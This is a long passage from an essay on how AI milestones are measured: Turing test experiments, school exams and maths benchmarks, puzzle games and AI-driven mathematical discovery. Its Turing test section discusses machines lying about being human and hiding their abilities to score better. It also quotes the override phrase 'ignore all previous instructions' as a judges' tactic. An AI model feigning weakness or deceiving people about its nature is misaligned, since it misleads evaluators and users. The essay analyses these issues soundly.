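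Rahimov and colleagues attribute other researchers' more favourable results to the five-minute limit. Their data don't support this very well, because judges who took longer were no more likely to be right. The prompt may have mattered more. They told GPT-4-Turbo to make grammatical errors but also to use formal language, write at most two sentences and rarely ask questions in return, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Even GPT-4o, a newer model, did no better than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games when it had only the basic prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model with an unhelpful prompt, would probably have lost in games of any length. The same may be true of ChatGPT-4 in a small study by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría that Rahimov and colleagues describe, in which judges correctly identified it in nine of ten WhatsApp sessions of about seven minutes.

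Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model in two versions of the Turing test. In the simple version, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, judges talked to a human and a machine for five minutes, after a short quiz to exclude people who hadn't read the instructions. If the judge was right, the judge and the human witness each earned an extra 50 cents, doubling their pay. Between 29 and 41 people judged each condition. When the model had a persona, accuracy rose from 44% in the simple version to 71% in the enhanced one. Without a persona, it rose from 68% to 93%.

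This is good evidence that the settings can decide the outcome, but it doesn't show which setting did so, because the time, the direct comparison, the quiz and the money all changed together. The simple version is also flawed because the partner was always a machine, so a participant who distrusted everyone would have scored 100%. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) as the LLaMA that Jones and Bergen tested. It still came remarkably close to Turing's mark in the enhanced version. Judges caught it with its persona in 22 of 31 games, and if they had caught it in 21, it would have fulfilled his forecast.

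In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran one of the most recent tests, which also had the longest games. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports three-party games in Finnish, with no time limit, that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

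To address the question of who deserves credit for the persona, the researchers also described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the imitator's prompt. It proposed an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short messages, hesitates, forgets details and avoids sounding too balanced or analytical. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Bergen's doubt about whether models can figure out how to seem human looks much weaker after this result.

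However, the games were long mainly because the participants were busy. Everyone played judge and witness at once, and the average judge asked only about five questions, fewer than would fit into a fifteen-minute chat. Matching the lengths removed one clue that judges might have used. The sample is also small. Segersven and Henttonen score judges from −1, if all are wrong, to 1, if all are right. The average was 0.03, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.33. This result is most consistent with guessing, but the judges' true accuracy could have been as high as about two-thirds. If a machine passes whenever the judges' score is not significantly different from chance, passing is easier with fewer judges.

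A harder variant replaces the anonymous human with somebody the judge knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had it impersonate that author to twenty friends and colleagues. Thirteen picked the real author, too few to rule out guessing. The rules gave each conversation a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. This was meant to stop friends from simply asking about a shared memory, as an adversarial judge would want to do.

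The evidence by late 2026 supports the claim that good language models, given a suitable persona, can pass as human to ordinary judges for at least fifteen minutes of text conversation. None of these experiments resembles the Kurzweil–Kapor test, with its two-hour interviews and ranking. The judges in most of them were students, online workers or volunteers, and the highest reward for catching the machine was 50 cents.

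### What the judges go by

People who agree on the results can still disagree about what the results mean. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three views: that language models have passed the test and are therefore intelligent, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they have not passed. The judges' behaviour is useful evidence in this dispute.

Turing imagined interrogators asking for poems, sums and chess moves. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in half. Only 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style and how smoothly the conversation went.

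The scores make more sense as a measure of social imitation than of intelligence. GPT-4.5 has the same knowledge with or without a persona, yet the persona raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o can write working software and summarise a legal contract, but it did no better than ELIZA, which matches keywords in a message and fills in stock phrases. A useful measure of intelligence would not put those two level. In a test of social imitation, GPT-4o is at a disadvantage because a polite, well-informed assistant doesn't sound much like a stranger chatting on a messaging app. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

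Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't make a machine seem more human than a real person in half of its three-party games, as the test requires. They are right that a program needs real conversational ability to get this far, as ELIZA's losses show. But once both witnesses can hold a conversation, the interrogator may have only their style to tell them apart.

Judges' beliefs about machines also affect the outcome. In the Finnish test, sixteen participants treated colloquial language as a sign of a human. They used this rule in 23 assessments and were right in only two, usually because the colloquial answer came from ChatGPT. The rule had once been sensible. In earlier imitation games between human groups, where an outsider pretends to belong, language was the most reliable clue. If people learn that models can write colloquially, the same model could do worse in a later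 test.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and had software decide which conversation in each pair involved two humans. The original judges had been right 55% of the time on these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right 78% of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, 89%. Some of the software's advantage may come from training on text by the older models it was detecting. Still, the transcripts must contain plenty of evidence of machine authorship that people either didn't notice or didn't know how to use.

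The persona removed most of the clues that a reader can put into words. Against machines with a persona, Claude's accuracy fell to 59% and the human judges' to 40%, while GPTZero, which relies on statistical regularities in the text, did about as well as before. Experts therefore might not easily catch these models by reading more closely. Their main advantage would be in choosing the questions. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most often right when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", although the people who thought of doing this may have been better judges anyway.

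Judges who know a subject from experience can also use that knowledge to tell a machine from a person. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A five-minute conversation with a randomly chosen stranger will rarely reach such a subject.

### Feigned weakness and the expert interrogator

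A common objection to the Turing test is that it rewards deception. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models". A machine that honestly answers "are you human?" loses at once. Respondents in the 2009 survey pointed out that a machine also has to hide its strengths. One of the most reliable reasons Jones and Bergen's judges gave for their verdicts was that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. Turing expected machines to hide their strengths and didn't mind. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by a hundred.

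The Turing test has a serious defect as a measure of ability, because a machine can earn points by appearing less able than it is. A developer who wanted a high score would work on making the machine imitate human typos and hesitation, which are useless in an assistant or a scientist.

Defenders of the test reply that all this depends on the weak settings. The interrogator can test anything that people can do in writing. He can ask for a proof, a short story, the cause of a bug in a program or an explanation of why a joke is funny, and then follow up on the answer. Turing compared the game to an oral exam that checks whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it. Rahimov and colleagues want to make the test more like this, with experienced evaluators, longer sessions and human witnesses who are experts in a field such as software engineering.

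The reply works because ability is easy to hide but hard to fake. A machine that can do long division can pretend that it can't, but one that can't do it can't keep giving correct answers for two hours. The lies that the test requires therefore all make the machine look less capable than it is. If a skilled interrogator tests a wide range of abilities and the machine keeps up with the human witness throughout, it must have at least those abilities and may have many more.

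How much passing the Turing test establishes depends on the human witness. If an interrogator asks for a proof in number theory and neither witness can supply one, he learns nothing about which is the machine. A program with no mathematical ability could therefore pass if the human has none either. The test can check an ability that people can express in text only if the human witnesses have it. With ordinary adults as witnesses, even a perfect interrogator can establish only that the machine matches ordinary adults. A two-hour test is also too short to check work that takes people weeks, such as learning an unfamiliar trade or carrying a research project through its setbacks.

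A test with expert interrogators also still requires the machine to impersonate a human as well as think. Experts may learn to recognise habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with ability, and if the rules let them run the transcript through a detector like GPTZero, they could catch a machine that had matched the human on every question. Failing a long adversarial test would therefore be little evidence that the machine lacked ability until somebody found out what gave it away, although passing would be strong evidence of broad ability in text. Forecasters who use such a test to date human-level AI should expect machines to pass it later than they acquire the abilities it is meant to measure, and possibly much later if developers see no reason to remove the remaining signs that identify them as machines.

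## School-level problem solving: the exam and the child behind it

A machine could meet the third-grade milestone by scoring as well as an eight- or nine-year-old on a school test, or by having the general abilities of a child that age. Such a child can do far more than a test covers, such as learning a board game by watching, noticing that a story makes no sense and carrying a glass of water across a room. Teachers can leave these abilities out of a test because all their pupils have them, but a machine that passes the test may lack them.

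A machine with all of a child's abilities could pass the exam, so a consistent forecaster can't predict a later date for passing the exam than for matching the child. Confusing the two milestones therefore leads to errors in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone means a child's general abilities and gives 2030 as her 50% year, which was also the median of the 2009 panel. The organisers then settle the question with a written exam that a machine passed in 2020. She will seem ten years too pessimistic, even if no machine matches a child until 2045 and her date was really too early. A colleague who was thinking of the exam will seem too optimistic if the organisers wait for a machine that matches the child. The wording in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* fits either reading, so nobody knows which mistake to correct for in the panel's median. Forecasting questions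 that require a stated score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at least avoid this confusion.

### Science exams without the diagrams

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle spent years trying to build a machine that could pass school science exams. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes a public contest that the institute opened in October 2015. Contestants had four months to write a program that could answer multiple-choice questions for eighth-graders (aged thirteen or fourteen). Of the 780 teams that took part, 170 submitted a final program. To stop anyone from answering by hand, the organisers hid 2,583 real questions among almost 19,000 artificial ones.

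Guessing among the four options would score 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, reached 59.31%. His program searched study guides, textbooks and Wikipedia for passages that matched the question and each possible answer, and he estimated that this alone would have scored up to 55%. The rest came from clues such as the length of the answers. Searching works well for a question about how many chromosomes a human cell contains, but badly for one about what can be learned from earthquakes about the planet's history, because one of the wrong options is a true statement about when the dinosaurs died out. All three prizewinners thought scores of 80% and above would require deeper reasoning about science.

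Three years later the institute's own system, Aristo, scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade science questions and over 83% on those for the final year of high school (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*). Aristo combined eight programs. Some searched for matching text and others reasoned over stored facts, but most of the improvement came from two built on language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The result closest to the third-grade milestone is Aristo's average of 92.8% on the 2017 to 2019 fourth-grade exams, which are for nine- and ten-year-olds.

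These percentages cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about 45% of the fourth-grade exam and 25% of the eighth-grade one. If every question carried equal marks and unanswered questions earned none, Aristo would score about 42% on the fourth-grade exam and 23% on the eighth-grade one. New York's pass mark, which also takes laboratory work into account, is 65%. Clark and colleagues say they left out the diagrams because they were studying language, which is reasonable for a research project. But a pupil who skipped every question with a picture would fail, and so would Aristo if the milestone required it to sit the whole exam.

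### GSM8K and the arithmetic of several steps

Mathematics tests for AI took a similar course. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that OpenAI paid people to write. Each takes between two and eight steps and requires little beyond addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one, so the set is rather hard for a third-grader. Here is an invented problem of the same kind:

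A teacher buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils. She gives 3 pencils to each of her 35 pupils and sells the rest for 20 cents each. How much money does she get?

1. She buys 6 × 24 = 144 pencils.
2. She gives away 35 × 3 = 105 of them.
3. That leaves 144 − 105 = 39.
4. She sells those for 39 × $0.20 = $7.80.

No single step is difficult, but the solver has to work out from the text which quantities to combine and in what order, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will solve 66% of four-step problems and 43% of eight-step ones. At 99% per step, the figures are 96% and 92%, so a modest gain in reliability can raise the score a great deal. Writing the steps down also matters. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

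Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in their results and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported a score of 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly eight million times fewer. A forecast based on when models would reach the estimated size would have been much too late. The estimate applied only if the training method and the 7,500 training problems stayed the same. *TinyGSM* instead used a large set of training problems written by GPT-3.5, with solutions written as short computer programs. It also trained a second model to pick the best of several attempted solutions, an idea that Cobbe and colleagues had proposed in the same paper as their estimate.

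GPT-4o scored 95.2% on GSM8K in 2024. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so scores can rise very little further, and the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. Today's leading models can also read diagrams and write out answers, so the science exam questions that Aristo skipped are no longer an obvious barrier. It would be surprising if one of these models failed a complete fourth-grade exam.

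### Remembering the answers

GSM8K is public, so its test problems and solutions may be in the enormous amounts of internet text that companies use to train language models. Researchers call this contamination. A model may then give the right answer because that answer was in its training data, just as a pupil could get full marks by finding the exam paper in advance.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which people wrote without help from a language model. The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so they tested that too. Participants shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems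 and 4.1 old ones.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse. Models that were more likely to produce the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Their developers might have removed the test problems from the training data, or the models might have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation inflated these scores but can't account for most of them.

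A new test stays uncontaminated only while its problems are secret, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish theirs by June 2025. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) warns that a good score from Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 set of altered GSM8K problems, might reflect familiarity with the set, which had been public for months before the model's training data cutoff.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

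*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The pencil problem might become one about a coach with 7 boxes of 30 tennis balls. A pupil who understands the method for one version should be able to solve the others.

They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each problem includes a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. In the pencil problem, such a sentence might be "five of the pencils are slightly shorter than the others". The teacher still gets $7.80, but a solver who tries to use every number will subtract the five pencils and answer $6.80. Two models made this mistake in a problem about a boy picking kiwis, leaving five kiwis out of the total because they were described as smaller than average.

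The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the 25 models solved.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models matched each problem to solution steps in their training data instead of reasoning. The effect of new names and numbers is weak evidence for this. There are only 100 original problems, so a model that can solve 87% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 80% to 94% on them by chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change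 in only eight. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, and failing at harder arithmetic is a different weakness from failing to understand the problem. When they allowed for the larger numbers, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant.

Luck can't explain GPT-4o's 32-point drop in the last column. The models may have tried to use the five short pencils because every number in a school problem normally matters. Children might make the same mistake, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report no scores for them. The researchers gave two of the smaller models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant sentence. One model did no better and the other did slightly worse, so for those two, at least, the problem went beyond assuming that every number matters.

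Newer models are generally harder to distract. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant but on-topic sentences to the same 100 problems. The scores of two models from 2025 hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 98% to 97%, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%. The older GPT-4o-mini dropped from 89% to 68%. The added sentences may have been easier to ignore than the ones in GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote to look relevant.

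Smaller models still have trouble with word problems that contain irrelevant information. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points when distracting information was added to word problems in Bengali, even though they wrote about five times as much text per problem as ordinary models. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), irrelevant sentences that seemed to call for a calculation lowered scores by about ten points. Sentences with the same numbers but no apparent bearing on the calculation lowered scores by five to seven points, and sentences without numbers had no measurable effect.

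Rewording a problem can lower some leading models' scores far more than others'. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrites competition problems in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 52%. The rewritings include scrambled text that no pupil would face, so this result matters little for the third-grade milestone, but it does show that two models with similar exam scores may not be equally reliable outside the exam.

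Golsefid's most interesting result is that, on problems with no answer, models noticed missing information far more often than impossible premises. All four models she tested flagged missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. A premise is impossible if, for example, the teacher with 144 pencils gives 5 to each of her 35 pupils, which would take 175. Faced with such premises, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise mostly went ahead with the arithmetic. Golsefid had told the models to give a numerical answer, which may have encouraged this, but the same instruction didn't stop them from flagging missing information. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, objected to impossible premises most often, at 47%, so being better at arithmetic evidently doesn't make a model more likely to check whether a situation is possible.

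Third-graders don't always notice when a problem can't be answered. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told children of about seven to nine how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an answer. A machine that does the same may be closer to a real eight-year-old than its critics assume.

### Puzzles that need no schooling

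A test of the child's general abilities should avoid anything a machine could have learned from textbooks. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, a blue square might gain a red border in one pair and a blue L-shape might gain one in the next, while the green shapes don't change. Given a grid with a blue cross and a green cross, the solver should put a red border around only the blue one. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the solutions to other puzzles helps much less than it does with school problems.

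ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small games instead. Players must work out the controls and the goal by trying things, much as a child learns an unfamiliar game, and the foundation reports that people can solve every game. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

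On every move, the harness sends the model a description of the current position, turns the model's reply into a move, and sends back a description of the result. It also controls what the model keeps from one request to the next, and the two harnesses differed in this. If Astra had worked out on its tenth move that yellow tiles open doors, it could use that conclusion on its eleventh with the adapted harness, but might have to work it out again with the standard one.

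The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can all use the same standard software. The 99.9% seems fairer for a comparison with a child, since a child doesn't lose her train of thought after every move. Astra also learned quickly, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society. The claim that machines couldn't learn simple games that anyone can play was true in March but out of date by September.

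ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, and it shouldn't be treated as proof of a child's abilities either. The comparison is with a median person rather than an eight-year-old, which makes the result more impressive. But the games are short and played on a screen, where a bad move breaks nothing, so a machine could master all of them and still be unable to carry the glass of water.

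### Why children and machines find different things hard

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get better at seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and people find it hard because evolution has had little time to improve it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

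Another reason is that language models are trained on books and websites, which are full of worked arithmetic, but people seldom write down what everybody can see. Clark and colleagues tested Aristo, a system that scored over 90% on eighth-grade science, with questions about everyday events. In one example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk, and the task is to work out how many objects he is holding. Aristo chose the right answer out of four only 6% of the time, worse than guessing, because it had a slight preference for "three".

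Exams hide this kind of weakness because they are designed to separate strong pupils from weak ones, and a question that every pupil gets right doesn't help with that. Clark and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ernest Davis with pointing out in 2016 that standardised tests therefore leave out things that people find easy, such as counting a few objects, putting events in order and spotting obviously impossible situations. Ten years later, Golsefid's models still handled impossible situations worst. An exam is a much better measure of a child than of a machine, because it leaves out abilities that the child is sure to have but the machine may lack.

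The gaps described by Moravec's paradox can close quickly, however, when developers work on them. Aristo answered the counting questions almost perfectly once Clark and colleagues trained it on similar ones, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. A single list of childishly easy tasks is therefore a weak test of whether a machine has a child's general abilities, because developers can train it for those tasks, while a child can do them without preparing for them specifically. A better test would draw on a large supply of everyday tasks that developers had not seen. Whoever writes it would also have to decide whether the machine needs a body. That decision alone could move the forecast date by many years for a forecaster who expects robots to lag behind software.

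## Nobel-quality science: discovery as the yardstick

Unlike a school exam question, an open scientific question has no known answer, so a machine that answers one has done something useful even if it can do nothing else. The 2009 panel gave a median date of 2045 for AI "performing Nobel-quality scientific work", but the phrase doesn't specify what work would qualify or how much of it the machine would have to do.

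A Nobel-quality discovery must be important, new and correct. For a forecast about AI, the machine must also deserve the credit, rather than the people using it. Most new, correct results are unimportant. For example, a program could multiply two 500-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but the answer would interest no one. Novelty is harder to establish for a language model than for a person, because the model has trained on so much published work. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found existing solutions in papers he hadn't known about.

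A result can take years to confirm when other laboratories have to repeat the experiment. The credit an AI system deserves for a discovery can fall anywhere between that of a telescope, which nobody credits with discovering a planet, and that of a doctoral student, who gets credit even if her supervisor suggested the topic.

### Why the prize itself is a poor judge

A forecaster who relied on the Nobel committees to judge scientific importance might wait decades. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and won the physics prize in 2013, after experimenters had found it. John Hopfield described the Hopfield neural network in 1982 and won in 2024. If a machine made a great discovery in 2045 and the committee took 25 years to honour it, a forecaster who had correctly predicted 2045 would look 25 years too optimistic.

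Nobel committees also pass over great work. Einstein's prize cited his law of the photoelectric effect, not relativity, so a system that passed Hassabis's Einstein Test would have rediscovered a theory that never won a Nobel Prize.

No machine can win a Nobel Prize under the present rules, because the science prizes go to people, at most three at a time. There is also no Nobel Prize for mathematics, the field where AI systems have achieved most, and the nearest equivalent, the Fields Medal, also goes only to people. A more workable milestone would be a panel's judgment that a discovery would deserve a prize if a person had made it. This would settle forecasts much sooner, though the result would depend on who sat on the panel.

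The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry is the closest thing to a test case. David Baker won half of it for designing new proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from published experimental structures to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. A 2020 competition tested programs on proteins whose structures laboratories had not yet released, so no program could look them up. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100.

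AlphaFold's predictions were important and new, and the competition tested their accuracy fairly, but it's hard to decide how much credit the software deserves. Biologists had been posing the problem for half a century, experimenters had supplied the training data, and DeepMind's researchers designed the program. The Nobel committee honoured AlphaFold's makers, much as an earlier committee had honoured the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope. If the milestone requires only that software make the decisive predictions in prizewinning work, a forecaster could date it to 2020. AlphaFold wouldn't meet a milestone that requires software to work as a scientist, because it can't decide which protein is worth studying or what to do with its shape.

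### Asking for autonomy or for breadth

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano asks for much more in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021). His goal is a highly autonomous system that by 2050 makes major discoveries, some worthy of a Nobel Prize. He wants its science to be indistinguishable in quality from that of the best human scientists. Because he compares the quality of the work, the machine doesn't have to hide its strengths as it would in a Turing test. AlphaFold would fail because people did nearly everything except predict the structures. Any system that met Kitano's goal would also meet the 2009 milestone, so a consistent forecaster can't give his goal an earlier date.

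Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It would also carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

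Amodei's definition changes the milestone from a discovery to an ability. A system could meet it before discovering anything, and a system that made one great discovery in chemistry might still fail on biology or writing. The definition also requires more breadth than any laureate has, since a Nobel-winning chemist may write no better than most people. It is harder to verify than a discovery, because no single event would show that a system had met it and no one has specified how to test whether a system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner".

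### Which steps of research machines did in 2026

Research involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, running an experiment or constructing a proof, checking the result and judging its importance. AlphaFold did part of one of these steps. The systems of 2026 did more, but they did some steps much better than others.

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests the middle steps of research. It is a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected edition with 43 problems. Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the set saturated. This is strong evidence of mathematical skill, but Epoch supplied questions it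 knew had answers, and researchers rarely know that when they start.

Open problems don't come with that assurance. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, including this one. OpenAI's version includes a smooth outside force, which the institute's official statement of the problem allows.

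On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The number of distinct discoveries is less clear. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

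People had posed these famous problems but sometimes did very little after that. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Over a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. It improved a known partial result, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude therefore chose the approach, did the mathematics and much of the checking, after Sumner had chosen a question that mathematicians had long considered important.

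The evidence from laboratory science is thinner. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, reported Anthropic's September announcement of the discovery. The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported the reply of a Copenhagen group, which said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, Claude may still have contributed something, but the enzyme is a poor example of a machine forming its own hypothesis. To judge Claude's contribution, somebody would have to go through what the group told it and see how much was left to find, because checking the chemistry wouldn't show that.

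Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the process in a field where the results are hard to check automatically. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished papers in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out similarly. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. Still, the agents fell short on work that no program could mark for them, which is where the mathematical results provide least evidence. (If agents could do such research well, they might speed up the development of AI itself, one of the proposed routes to superintelligence.)

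### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematical result closest to Nobel quality came on 20 November 2026. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number s is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of s is exactly ½.

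These zeros limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, the count of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most about x to the power θ, ignoring factors that grow slowly. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰. If θ is ½, as Riemann thought, the estimate for that count is off by no more than about 10¹⁰. If θ were ¾, the error could be as large as 10¹⁵.

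The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the zeta function have no zeros with real part greater than some θ below 1, and a proof of it was the most striking of OpenAI's October results. Number theorists have since worked through the argument. Quanta Magazine reports that they expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connects old ones. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of the ingredients without putting them together. Combining known ideas in a way that nobody else has managed can be a great discovery, so the lack of new concepts doesn't disqualify the proof.

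Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, as well as the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. Unlike a language model, the kernel is an old-fashioned, literal program, so it rejects arguments that are plausible but faulty.

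Lean doesn't check whether the theorem it has verified is the famous one. If someone had typed a weaker statement under the name "Riemann hypothesis", its kernel would have accepted a proof of that statement. The maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, therefore checked four things. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared a day after Alpöge's announcement, describes these checks.

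1. Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, before Alpöge used it.
2. Dozens of people compiled his code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

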